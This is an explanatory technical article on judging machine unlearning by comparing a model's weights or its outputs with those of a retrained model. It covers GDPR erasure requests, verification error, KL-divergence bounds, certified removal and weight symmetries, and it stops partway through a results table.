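# Judging machine unlearning by comparing model outputs rather than model parameters

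## What unlearning should achieve and why a retrained model is the standard

Machine unlearning alters a trained machine-learning model so that it resembles a model that never saw certain training samples. Researchers can judge this resemblance by comparing the altered model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) with those of a model retrained without the samples, or by giving both models the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and researchers disagree about which to trust. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and data protection law motivated most of the early work.

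### A deletion request

Suppose a company trains a model to estimate age from photographs of faces, and one of the people photographed later wants her photograph removed. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition based on this scenario, which drew nearly 1,200 teams.

In the European Union she can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* obliges the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to erase personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. It also lists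 five exceptions that allow a controller to refuse, including freedom of expression and legal claims.

Say that she has the right and the company deletes the file. The age model stays exactly as it was, because training has already turned the photograph into small changes of the weights. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), x(t))

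Here w(t) is the weights after t steps, x(t) is the small batch of samples used at that step, L is the loss (a measure of the model's error on the batch), ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. A photograph used at step 100 therefore changes the weights from which step 101 starts, and so changes how other people's photographs affect the model from then on. Subtracting the photograph's own updates would leave these indirect effects in place.

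Regulators describe the same difficulty. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, although models usually contain no records that can be isolated. The French data protection authority, CNIL, writes in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that each piece of data makes a diffuse contribution to a neural network, and that methods for tracing it are still a research topic.

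Whether data protection law applies to a trained model as well as its training data depends on the case. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. This tests whether personal data can leak, not whether the model resembles a retrained one. Where the GDPR does apply to a model and the controller still has the training data, CNIL regards retraining as a way to answer an erasure request. It wants controllers to consider retraining unless the burden on them would be disproportionate, and it lets them combine several requests into one periodic retraining. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report that the EDPB commissioned but whose views it does not necessarily share, Shrishak (2025)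 takes the firmer position that erasure requires deleting both the data and its influence on the trained model.

### Original, unlearned and retrained models

D is the full training set. The *forget set* F contains the samples whose influence the company wants to remove, here the woman's photographs. The *retain set*, D∖F, contains everything else. Training on D gives the *original model*. An unlearning method takes the original model and the forget set and returns the *unlearned model*. Running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone gives the *retrained model*.

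The retrained model is the standard because nothing in it can come from the forget set. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the "de facto gold standard" of the field. This standard also implies that an unlearned model need not fail on the forget set. A model that never saw a particular woman's face may still guess her age correctly because it learned from thousands of other faces, and in that case the unlearned model should guess it correctly too. Triantafillou and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that unlearning in the classic sense removes only the additional knowledge that the model gained by training on the forget set.

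A score due to Feldman (2020), which they reproduce, expresses that addition for a single sample x with label y:

mem(x) = Pr[f(x) = y, with f trained on D] − Pr[f(x) = y, with f trained on D without x]

If 99% of models trained with a photograph get its age group right, and 97% of models trained without it also do, the score is 0.02 and there is almost nothing to unlearn for that photograph. For a picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair, the score is close to 1, because hardly any model would produce that label without being trained on the picture.

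Retraining takes a lot of compute and is often impractical for large models. Researchers therefore distinguish exact unlearning, which produces models with the same statistical distribution as retraining, from approximate unlearning, which only comes close. According to Shrishak, the best-known exact method short of full retraining is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated). It splits the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the sample. The saving disappears if the forget set includes samples from every shard, and the combined model may also be less accurate than an ordinary one.

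Approximate methods start from the original model and adjust it. Some train it further to raise its loss on the forget set. Others estimate how much the removed samples contributed and correct the weights, or undo updates recorded during training. The 2023 competition allowed entrants roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. Approximate methods give up the guarantee that retraining provides, and often some quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) report in their survey *Machine Unlearning* that unlearned models typically perform worse than retrained ones, and sharply worse when the method deletes very many samples.

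### Equal weights or equal outputs

Training the age model twice on the same photographs produces two different sets of weights, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. Even when both are fixed, rounding in floating-point arithmetic can lead to different final weights, which is one reason to object to measuring the distance between two individual models. A training procedure and a dataset therefore determine a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one model from it.

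Shrishak takes this as a reason to doubt the standard itself, since retraining from scratch could give different models. This is a reasonable objection to comparing an unlearned model with one particular retrained model, but it is much weaker against the formal definitions, which compare the distribution of unlearned models with the distribution of retrained ones.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, noticed that such a comparison is still ambiguous, because a model can be two kinds of object. It can be a list of weights, that is, a point in a space with very many dimensions. It can also be a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights happen to produce it. Let H(D) be the distribution of models trained on D, let H(D∖F) be the distribution of retrained models, and let U(H(D)) be the distribution that results from applying the unlearning method U to models drawn from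 H(D). Thudi and colleagues state the two resulting notions of exact unlearning for a single removed sample, but they carry over directly to a forget set:

- Definition 1: d_w(U(H(D)), H(D∖F)) = 0, where d_w measures the difference between two distributions of weights.
- Definition 2: d_out(U(H(D)), H(D∖F)) = 0, where d_out measures the difference between two distributions of input-output maps.

Retraining satisfies both definitions, but another method could satisfy only the second, because the first is stricter. A model's weights determine its outputs, so equal distributions of weights imply equal distributions of outputs. The reverse does not hold, because swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A method that retrained the model and then sorted its hidden units by size would satisfy the second definition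 and generally fail the first, even though the result would retain no trace of the forget set.

Approximate unlearning relaxes either definition by allowing a small distance instead of requiring zero. Even that takes a lot of compute to check, because estimating a distribution of models means training many of them. Thudi and colleagues observe that developers of approximate methods often compare individual models instead, by their weights or their outputs.

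### (ε, δ)-unlearning

The most common way of making "close" precise comes from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let A(D∖F) be a retrained model and U(A(D), F, D) an unlearned one, both random. The method U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set B of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ B] + δ

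Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ B] + δ

This means that unlearned and retrained models have any given property with nearly the same probability. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) calls unlearning exact when ε and δ are both zero, which makes the two distributions identical, and approximate otherwise. Some versions of the definition require the bound to hold for every dataset and every forget set. The organisers of the 2023 competition used a weaker version, which fixes the dataset and forget set in advance.

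The inequalities also limit anyone who tries to tell the two kinds of model apart. Hand an examiner one model, and let the examiner decide whether it is unlearned or retrained. Call the rate at which the examiner takes unlearned models for retrained ones FPR (false positive rate), and the rate of the opposite mistake FNR (false negative rate). Then Triantafillou and colleagues, adapting a result from differential privacy, have for any test whatsoever

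FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, an examiner who makes both mistakes equally often errs at least 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With ε = 0.69 (so that e^ε is about 2) and δ = 0, the error rate can fall to a third. For approximate methods on neural networks, researchers generally don't know ε from theory, so they estimate it from the error rates of the tests they can devise. A weak test underestimates ε, so the competition's organisers tried many decision rules and kept the most successful.

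The usual definition concerns weights, since B is a set of parameter values, but its bound also covers outputs. Take the statement "The model gives this photograph's correct age group a probability above 0.9." The weights that make this statement true form such a set, so the bound applies to it. A bound on outputs does not guarantee the same bound on weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* describes a mismatch between the definition's motivation and its formula. The motivation is that someone who observes outputs should learn no more about the forgotten data from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, but the usual formula constrains the distribution of the returned model itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow the distance to be measured between either weights or outputs, as long as retraining remains the baseline.

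### Logits, confidence, margin and membership tests

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here, *confidence* means the probability the model gives to the correct class. Suppose the age model has three age groups and gives a photograph the logits 5, 2 and 1. If the first group is correct, the model's confidence is about 0.94.

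Confidence values cluster near 1, where a difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is easy to overlook. Researchers often rescale confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads these values out and brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. The rescaled value, called the *margin*, measures how strongly the classifier favours the correct class over the others. In the example, it is about 2.7. A margin of zero means that the correct class is exactly as probable as all the others combined.

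A *membership test*, known in the literature as a membership inference attack, is a way to guess from a model's response whether a given sample was in its training data. It works because models tend to respond differently, usually with more confidence, to samples they were trained on. If a test indicates that the unlearned model was not trained on the woman's photograph, that is some evidence of unlearning. But the test may also wrongly indicate that the retrained model was trained on it. Thudi and colleagues therefore argue that lowering the test's score does not by itself show that a model has unlearned anything.

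### Removing samples and removing capabilities

Developers also use "unlearning" to mean making a language model lose a topic, a dangerous skill or a habit. Two position papers from 2026 agree that this differs from removing training samples and object to using one word for both, but they propose opposite remedies. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of samples, with retraining as the baseline, and would call the rest suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the removal of samples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only examples. Research that compares unlearned with retrained models mostly uses "unlearning" in the older sense of removing samples.

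Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The forget set consists of two circles and a star, and the retain set has several other circles but few stars. A model retrained on the retain set still classifies the two removed circles correctly but gets the star wrong. If the aim had been to remove the concepts "circle" and "star", this model would be a failure because it still classifies circles correctly. It should then be compared with a model trained without any circles or stars. Removing the influence of the forget set and removing a concept are the same aim only when the forget set contains every training example of that concept.

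Before a model can unlearn a capability, someone must decide what that capability includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget how to make bombs may keep the related chemistry, and whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France must also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. These questions can't be answered by listing samples, so there is no obvious retain set and no obvious retrained model. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, therefore measures whether accuracy falls on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards, which doesn't require a retrained model.

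Scores that reward a model for failing to answer are misleading when the aim is to remove samples. A model that refuses every question about the forget set scores perfectly, but a retrained model might have given a partly correct answer, in which case refusing deviates from the retrained standard. Such scores can also pass a model that the samples still influence. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model no longer reproduces those solutions but still solves hard problems of the same kind. This is acceptable only if the retrained model can solve them too. Otherwise, the solutions still influence the model's answers to questions that the forget set never contained.

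## Methods that compare the parameters of two models

When a retrained model is available, the most direct way to check an unlearned model is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. For example, a model with a single parameter w could be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimising the sum of ½(w − x)² over the samples x. The best choice of w is the mean, so the original model has w = 5, and retraining without 9 gives w = 3. If an approximate unlearning method starts from 5 and arrives at 3.2, its weight differs from the retrained model's by 0.2.

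The original weight is 2 away from the retrained weight and the unlearned weight is 0.2 away, so the method has covered nine tenths of the distance. This model predicts w for every input, so its predictions are also off by 0.2, and comparing parameters gives the same result as comparing outputs. The two comparisons agree because the loss has a single minimum, which makes every retraining run end at 3, and because the parameter is itself the prediction. Neural networks have neither property, but researchers still subtract their parameters in the same way.

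### Verification error

For a model with many weights, the subtraction becomes a Euclidean distance:

v = ‖w_u − w_r‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (w_u,i − w_r,i)² )

Here w_u and w_r are the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. Thudi and colleagues named this distance the *verification error*. Computing it requires one original model, one unlearned model and one retrained model. Researchers read a low value as a sign that the unlearned model is close to one that never saw the forget set, and a value of zero means the two models have identical weights.

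*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) made early use of the distance in a method meant to speed up retraining. The method stores the weights and the average gradient at every step of the original training. To remove r of the n samples, it replays the training from the same initial weights. Each replayed step needs the sum of the gradients over the retain set, which equals the sum over all n samples minus the sum over the r removed ones. Computing the gradients of the removed samples takes little compute because there are few of them. The method estimates the full sum from the stored average gradient, which it corrects for the distance between the replayed weights and the stored ones using an approximation to the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). It computes the full gradient exactly only in the first steps and at regular intervals after that.

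Wu and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at at least a fixed rate in every direction, the verification error of this method shrinks faster than r/n as the removed fraction r/n falls. The original model's distance from the retrained one is only of order r/n. For example, removing samples shifts the mean by r/n times the difference between the average removed sample and the average retained one, here ⅓ · (9 − 3) = 2.

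They then trained logistic regression models on four datasets, removed 100 random samples one after another, and measured both distances.

| Dataset | Original to retrained | DeltaGrad to retrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0050 | 0.00014 | 36 |
| covtype (forest types) | 0.0070 | 0.000020 | 350 |
| HIGGS (simulated physics events) | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 | 15 |
| RCV1 (news texts) | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 | 3,400 |

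A verification error is hard to interpret without the original model's distance, so the first column matters as much as the second. On HIGGS, a distance of 0.000025 means that nothing has been unlearned, since the original model has exactly that distance. On MNIST, a distance more than five times larger is a considerable success. Even with the original model's distance for comparison, as Thudi and colleagues concede, there is no scale for deciding how small the error must be.

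The setup of the DeltaGrad experiments also favoured the measure. The loss had one minimum, and the retrained model drew the same random batches as the original, minus the removed samples, so most training randomness cancelled out. Test accuracy differed between the two models by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point. For a two-layer neural network, where the proof does not apply, the method computed exact gradients wherever the loss was not locally convex. Its weights still stayed fairly close to the retrained ones, but it ran only about 1.4 times as fast as retraining, compared with up to 6.5 times for logistic regression.

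### Layer-wise distance

The same quantity remains in use under another name. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, present a software framework for evaluating unlearning in image classifiers. It includes a "layer-wise distance":

Layer = √( Σₗ Σᵢ (w_u^{l,i} − w_r^{l,i})² )

The index l runs over the layers and i over the weights within a layer. Despite the name, the formula sums over all the layers before taking the root, so it gives a single verification error for the whole network. The framework uses this error to judge "parametric equivalence" and lists output comparisons separately. As before, a smaller distance counts as better unlearning.

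To demonstrate the framework, Andreou and colleagues trained classifiers on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities and removed all the photographs of one person, for five people in turn. They used ten random seeds and retrained a model for every combination of seed and person. On ResNet18, a convolutional network trained from scratch, six unlearning methods had average distances between 31.5 and 32.3, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between seeds. The outputs varied far more. A retrained model never names the removed person, and neither did the model unlearned by random relabelling, which had a distance of 32.0. After UNSIR, which had a distance of 32.3, the model still recognised the removed person in 89% of held-out photographs. Plain fine-tuning had the smallest distance, but the model still recognised the person in 29%.

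On ViT, a transformer that started from pre-trained weights, the distances did vary, from 34 to 105. Fine-tuning produced the largest distance and lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points on the people it should still recognise. In a separate test that removed 0.1% of the photographs at random, one method produced a distance of 232 and lowered accuracy on other photographs by 91 points. Very large distances thus indicated badly damaged models, but among the less damaged ones, distance was a poor guide to whether the model still recognised the removed person. For ResNet18, a plausible explanation is that training randomness alone puts two networks about 32 apart, which would hide any effect of the forget set.

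### What a small verification error implies

Thudi and colleagues nevertheless defend the measure, because a small verification error implies that many other criteria hold as well. Their proof concerns the probability density of the final weights, P_u for unlearned models and P_r for retrained ones. At every point w,

|P_u(w) − P_r(w)| ≤ L · v̄

where v̄ is the verification error averaged over all the orders in which training can visit the samples, and L limits how steeply the density can change. The proof needs several assumptions:

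- Every run starts from the same initial weights and processes one sample at a time, in random order.
- Numerical effects add noise to the final weights, and this noise has the same distribution whether or not the training set includes the removed sample.
- The density of the noise has a bounded slope, as a Gaussian density does.
- The unlearning update depends only on the initial weights and the order of the data.

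The last assumption excludes many methods. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, records the weight updates during training and later reverses those that involved the forget set. These updates depend on the intermediate weights, so the bound does not cover the method. Because the assumption about noise is an approximation, the paper does not claim a strict guarantee like the one differential privacy gives.

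This bound also differs from (ε, δ)-unlearning because it limits the difference between two probability densities at each point, whereas the definition limits differences in probability. Two very spread-out distributions can have low density everywhere and still hardly overlap. Their densities then differ little at any point, although a test could easily tell the distributions apart.

For outputs, the implication needs fewer assumptions. With the input fixed, a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so the outputs of the two models converge as v approaches zero. For a finite set of inputs and weights close enough to the retrained ones, some constant K satisfies

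‖M_u(x) − M_r(x)‖₂ ≤ K · v

where M_u(x) and M_r(x) are the two models' outputs on input x. In the example of the mean, K is 1. In a deep network it may be very large, and then even a modest v leaves the outputs almost unconstrained. The reverse implication fails, as the example of swapped hidden units shows.

At the distances that occur in practice, a lower verification error does not necessarily mean a better result on a membership test. Thudi and colleagues trained 27 triples of original, retrained and amnesiac-unlearned image classifiers under different settings. They compared each verification error with a membership test's confidence that the removed sample had been in the training set. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. The correlation would have been clearly positive if smaller distances went with lower confidence.

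### Unlearning error, a proxy without retraining

Verification error has an obvious practical defect: anyone who can compute it already has the retrained model and could simply use that. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs only the original training run. They approximate every gradient during training by its value at the initial weights w₀ plus a correction for how far the weights have moved since. After t steps this gives

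w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σᵢ ∇L(w₀, xᵢ) + Σᵢ f(i)

f(i) = −η ∇²L(w₀, xᵢ) · ( −η Σ_{j<i} ∇L(w₀, xⱼ) + Σ_{j<i} f(j) )

where ∇²L is the Hessian. In the first sum, each batch has a term of its own and the order is irrelevant. To remove a sample from that sum, one adds its gradient back: (ηm/b) · ∇L(w₀, x*) for a sample x* that training visited in m epochs with batch size b. This is the paper's own unlearning method, *single-gradient unlearning*. It satisfies the fourth assumption above, because it uses no intermediate weights. The second sum contains the effect of each batch on the later ones. Removing x* from it would take about 1/b of the compute of the whole training run, so the method leaves it alone, and its size indicates how much error remains.

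Three steps of training on the earlier example show both parts. Training starts at w₀ = 0 with step size 0.1 and uses the samples in the order 9, 2, 4. The weight goes to 0.9, then 1.01, then 1.309, still far from the mean of 5. Without the step on 9, it ends at 0.58. Single-gradient unlearning subtracts the full 0.9 that the first step added and ends at 0.409, so the verification error is 0.171. The method subtracts too much because the steps on 2 and 4 had already reduced the effect of the first step to 0.729.

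To estimate this remainder in a large model, the authors keep only the largest part of the second sum, the terms with η². They replace the accumulated gradients by a proportional share of the total change in weights, and the Hessian by its largest singular value, averaged over the steps and written σ_avg. The result is the *unlearning error*:

e = η² · (‖w_t − w₀‖₂ / t) · σ_avg · t(t − 1)/2

A low value of e suggests that single-gradient unlearning will produce weights close to those from retraining. A developer can compute e from a single training run, before receiving any deletion requests. But the formula does not use the forget set, so it gives the same score for a typical photograph and for a mislabelled one that the model has memorised. It measures how hard a training run is to undo and cannot show whether a particular sample's influence is gone.

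The scale of e is also arbitrary. The accumulated gradients equal the change in weights divided by η, but the published formula omits this division. For the three training steps above, the published formula gives 0.013. Dividing by η gives 0.13, much closer to the true value of 0.171. The omission does not affect comparisons between models trained with the same step size, which are the ones the authors tested.

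In their experiments they trained a model for some time, continued for t further steps, and applied single-gradient unlearning to the first batch of the continuation. The retrained model started from the same checkpoint and skipped that batch. The correlation between unlearning error and verification error was:

- 0.93 and 0.97 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, when only the number of steps varied, at an early and a late stage of training;
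- 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, across 160 combinations of architecture, batch size, training length and regularisation;
- 0.91 and 0.81 on the same two datasets with amnesiac unlearning, across 104 combinations.

These correlations are high for such a rough derivation, but the test was narrow. The two models shared a checkpoint and the order of the remaining batches, and differed by a single batch. A model retrained from new random weights would be much further away, because of factors that e does not include.

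The formula also suggested that penalizing the spread of the logits during training would make models easier to unlearn, because the penalty keeps the weights closer to their starting point. On DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the penalty cut the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 with accuracy still at 92%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%, so a low error may simply mean that the model has learned little.

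### KL divergence between distributions of weights

Verification error depends on the random seeds of the two individual models being compared. Comparing distributions of weights avoids this dependence. The survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ranks similarity of distributions as a stronger guarantee than similarity of weights, which it ranks above similarity of final activations.

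Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, introduced a measure of this kind for deep networks:

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D∖F) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Here, p is the distribution of weights after training on all the data and applying the unlearning procedure S. The distribution q is that of the weights after training on the retain set and applying a second procedure S₀, which is not allowed to use the forget set. In practice, S₀ just adds random noise.

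The authors compare weights because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will compute from a model. They call any such computation a *readout function*. Examples are the model's answer to one photograph, a membership test, and the time the model needs to relearn the removed samples. They prove that the divergence between the two distributions of any readout is at most the divergence between the distributions of weights. A low divergence between the weight distributions therefore limits what anyone can learn about the forget set from the model, even with full access to it.

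The cost is that somebody must estimate two distributions. For a small logistic regression, Golatkar and colleagues trained 100 models with different seeds to approximate them. After unlearning one cluster of points, the divergence was below one nat (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). For a deep network they use an upper bound instead. Suppose that the unlearning procedure moves the weights w to h(w) and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and that the retrained weights w′ receive the same kind of noise. Then

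KL ≤ ½ · E[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ]

where the average runs over seeds, and w and w′ share a seed. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the right-hand side is the average of v²/(2σ²), the squared verification error divided by twice the variance of the noise.

In the example of the mean, v is 0.2. Noise with standard deviation 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, and noise with standard deviation 1 gives 0.02. Without noise, the two distributions are separate points, 3.2 and 3, and the divergence is infinite. So a developer can lower the divergence by moving the weights closer to the retrained ones or by adding noise, but adding noise makes the predictions worse.

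To move the weights, the authors derive a Newton step, w − H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the retain set. At w = 5 in the example, the gradient is (5 − 2) + (5 − 4) = 4 and the Hessian is 2, so the step leads to 5 − 4/2 = 3. This matches the retrained model exactly because the loss is quadratic. For deep networks, the authors' approximation of the Hessian was too crude for this step, so they skipped it and only added noise, mostly to weights that matter little for the retain set.

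The resulting bounds are weak. In a network that recognises ten celebrities, unlearning 100 photographs left a bound of about 3,300 nats on the remaining information and raised test error to 14.5%, compared with 10.3% after retraining. For a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the bound was about 458,000 nats. Even a divergence of five nats is compatible with a test that almost never errs. Bounds in the thousands may help compare two unlearning methods, but they do not show that either has removed the forget set's influence.

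### Certified removal

Whereas Golatkar and colleagues estimate what is left after unlearning, the designer of a certified removal method proves in advance how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones, then adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size. This guarantees (ε, δ)-unlearning, or a close variant of it, without retraining a model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They call it a very strong notion of removal and say that weaker ones may satisfy the data's owner equally well.

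A convex loss makes the first part of such a proof possible. Suppose that at the original weights no sample's gradient is longer than c, and that the average loss on the retain set curves upwards at a rate of at least μ. Training has reached the minimum, so the gradients of all n samples add up to zero. Take r samples away, and the remaining gradients add up to a vector of length at most r·c. Strong convexity turns this into a limit on the distance to the new minimum:

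‖w_original − w_retrained‖₂ ≤ r·c / (μ·(n − r))

For the mean, the gradient of the sample 9 at w = 5 has length 4 and μ is 1, so the limit is 4/2 = 2, which equals the true distance. An unlearning step then reduces this distance, and the proof must bound the distance that remains.

Adding random noise to both 3.2 and 3 hides the remaining difference between them. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution of scale s, the two resulting densities differ at any point by a factor of at most e^(0.2/s), so ε = 0.2/s and δ = 0. A scale of 0.2 is enough for ε = 1, but ε = 0.1 requires a scale of 2, and the noise is then on average as large as the effect of removing the 9. Wu and colleagues describe the same construction for DeltaGrad. With p weights, they make the scale of the noise on each weight proportional to an upper bound on √p times the verification error. For the 47,236 features of RCV1,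 √p is about 217, so even a tiny distance can require noticeable noise.

The noise also changes what the unlearned model is compared with. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition in which the unlearned model must be hard to distinguish from the model that some reference algorithm produces from the retain set alone. That algorithm may be retraining with added noise, which need not produce the same models as the developer's ordinary training procedure.

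The early certificates differ in what they require and in what they protect:

- Guo and colleagues cover linear models with L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a differentiable convex loss, such as logistic regression. Developers have to plan for removal from the start, because the method adds a random term to the training loss.
- Sekhari and colleagues (2021) cover strongly convex losses. As Thudi and colleagues describe it, their method corrects the final weights with the Hessian and adds noise. It allows more deletions than a model trained with differential privacy, which can lose only about n/√d samples before its guarantee becomes meaningless, where d is the number of weights.
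- Neel and colleagues (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, cover convex models and long sequences of requests, with a few steps of gradient descent for each. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains their distinction between perfect unlearning, where the guarantee extends to everything the algorithm stores between requests, and imperfect unlearning, where it covers only the final result.

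Some later work relaxes the guarantee instead of the conditions on the loss. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) allows the certificate to fail for a small fraction φ of the datasets that one might draw. For all other datasets, the certificate must hold for any removal of up to m samples.

None of this covers an ordinary neural network, whose loss has many minima and no positive μ. Certificates for non-convex losses now exist, although a 2024 survey by Li and colleagues said that certificates do not apply to such losses. Sarmasarkar and colleagues list four examples: Chourasia and Shah (2023), Chien and colleagues (2024), Koloskova and colleagues (2025), and Mu and Klabjan (2025). Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune the model with added noise while limiting the size of the weights. Mu and Klabjan's method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues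 training on the retain set. These certificates place conditions on the training procedure instead of on the shape of the loss, and those conditions can be hard to meet. For example, the formal analysis of rewind-to-delete assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, whereas developers normally train neural networks on small batches.

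## Theoretical arguments for and against judging unlearning by parameters

Verification error, KL divergence and certificates all treat closeness in weights as the goal. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit case against Euclidean distance in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. They object that nobody knows how small the distance has to be, that two networks can be far apart and compute the same function, and that retraining on the same data gives different weights each time. Comparing distributions of weights deals with the last problem, but it takes so many models that researchers usually compare outputs instead. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and some have partial remedies.

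### Different weights, same function

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ · relu(w₁x) + a₂ · relu(w₂x)

Consider a network that adds the outputs of two units, each computing a·relu(wx), where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit has (w, a) = (1, 2) and the second has (3, −1). For x = 1 the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Swapping the units gives −3 + 2 = −1, and the swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too. But it changes the list of weights from (1, 2, 3, −1) to (3, −1, 1, 2), a distance of √(4 + 9 + 4 + 9) = √26, or about 5.1. If one network were the unlearned model and the other the retrained one, the verification error would be about 5.1 even though the two models give the same output for every input.

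The hidden units in a layer of n units can be put in n! different orders without changing the model's outputs. For 512 units, that is more than 10^1,000 orders. Reordering also affects cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of weights. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction but only 0.13 in this example. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) raises the same objection to cosine similarity and therefore compares the models' output probabilities and logits, which reordering doesn't change.

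Like reordering, continuous symmetries change the weights without affecting the output. *WARP* (2025) describes these transformations, which can move the weights by any amount. In the small network, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing a₁ by 10 changes (w₁, a₁) from (1, 2) to (10, 0.2). This moves the weights by 9.2 and leaves the outputs the same. A larger factor moves the weights further.

An evaluator can undo some of this by aligning the networks before subtracting. Reordering one network's hidden units to best match the other's reduces the 5.1 to zero, and a fixed convention for the size of each unit's incoming weights removes the effect of rescaling. The order of the units is a minor problem in many unlearning experiments. The unlearned model starts from the original one, and if the retrained model starts from the same initial weights as the original did, the units mostly stay in the same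 order. The objection is strongest when the retrained model starts from fresh random weights.

Even after alignment, a large network's weights can vary in ways these symmetries don't describe. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* cites work on overparameterized networks in which the weights can move in some directions without changing the activations on any test sample.

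### Small shifts, different decisions

A small distance between parameters can be just as misleading. A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its two inputs is positive. For the input (100, 99), the sum is 100 − 99 = 1, so it answers "yes". Changing the weights to (1, −1.02) moves them a distance of only 0.02, but the sum becomes 100 − 100.98 = −0.98, so the answer changes to "no".

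This is consistent with the earlier bound, under which outputs differ by at most K times the verification error. Here K is the length of the input, about 141, so the bound allows the sum to change by up to 2.8. If the classifier converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function, the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 27%. With the same weights and the input rescaled to length 1, the answer still flips, but the probability only moves from 50.2% to 49.8%. So a shift of 0.02 may be serious or negligible, depending on the inputs the model receives.

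In deep networks, each layer can amplify the changes made by the layers before it. *Risk-Aware Output Control* cites a theorem by Bernstein and colleagues (2020) that gives an upper limit on the relative change in a network's output. One factor in the limit is the product of (1 + relative weight change) over all the layers, minus 1. For 16 layers that each change by 2%, this factor is 37%, and another factor, which depends on the network, also grows exponentially with depth. The actual change can be smaller than the limit, but Bernstein and colleagues also measured it in a 16-layer network and found that it grew almost exponentially with the size of the perturbation.

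The position paper also reports its own experiment, in which flipping the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five pre-trained image classifiers moved each model's full weight vector by at most 2% of its length.

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Images on which the top answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 11.9 | 23.6% |
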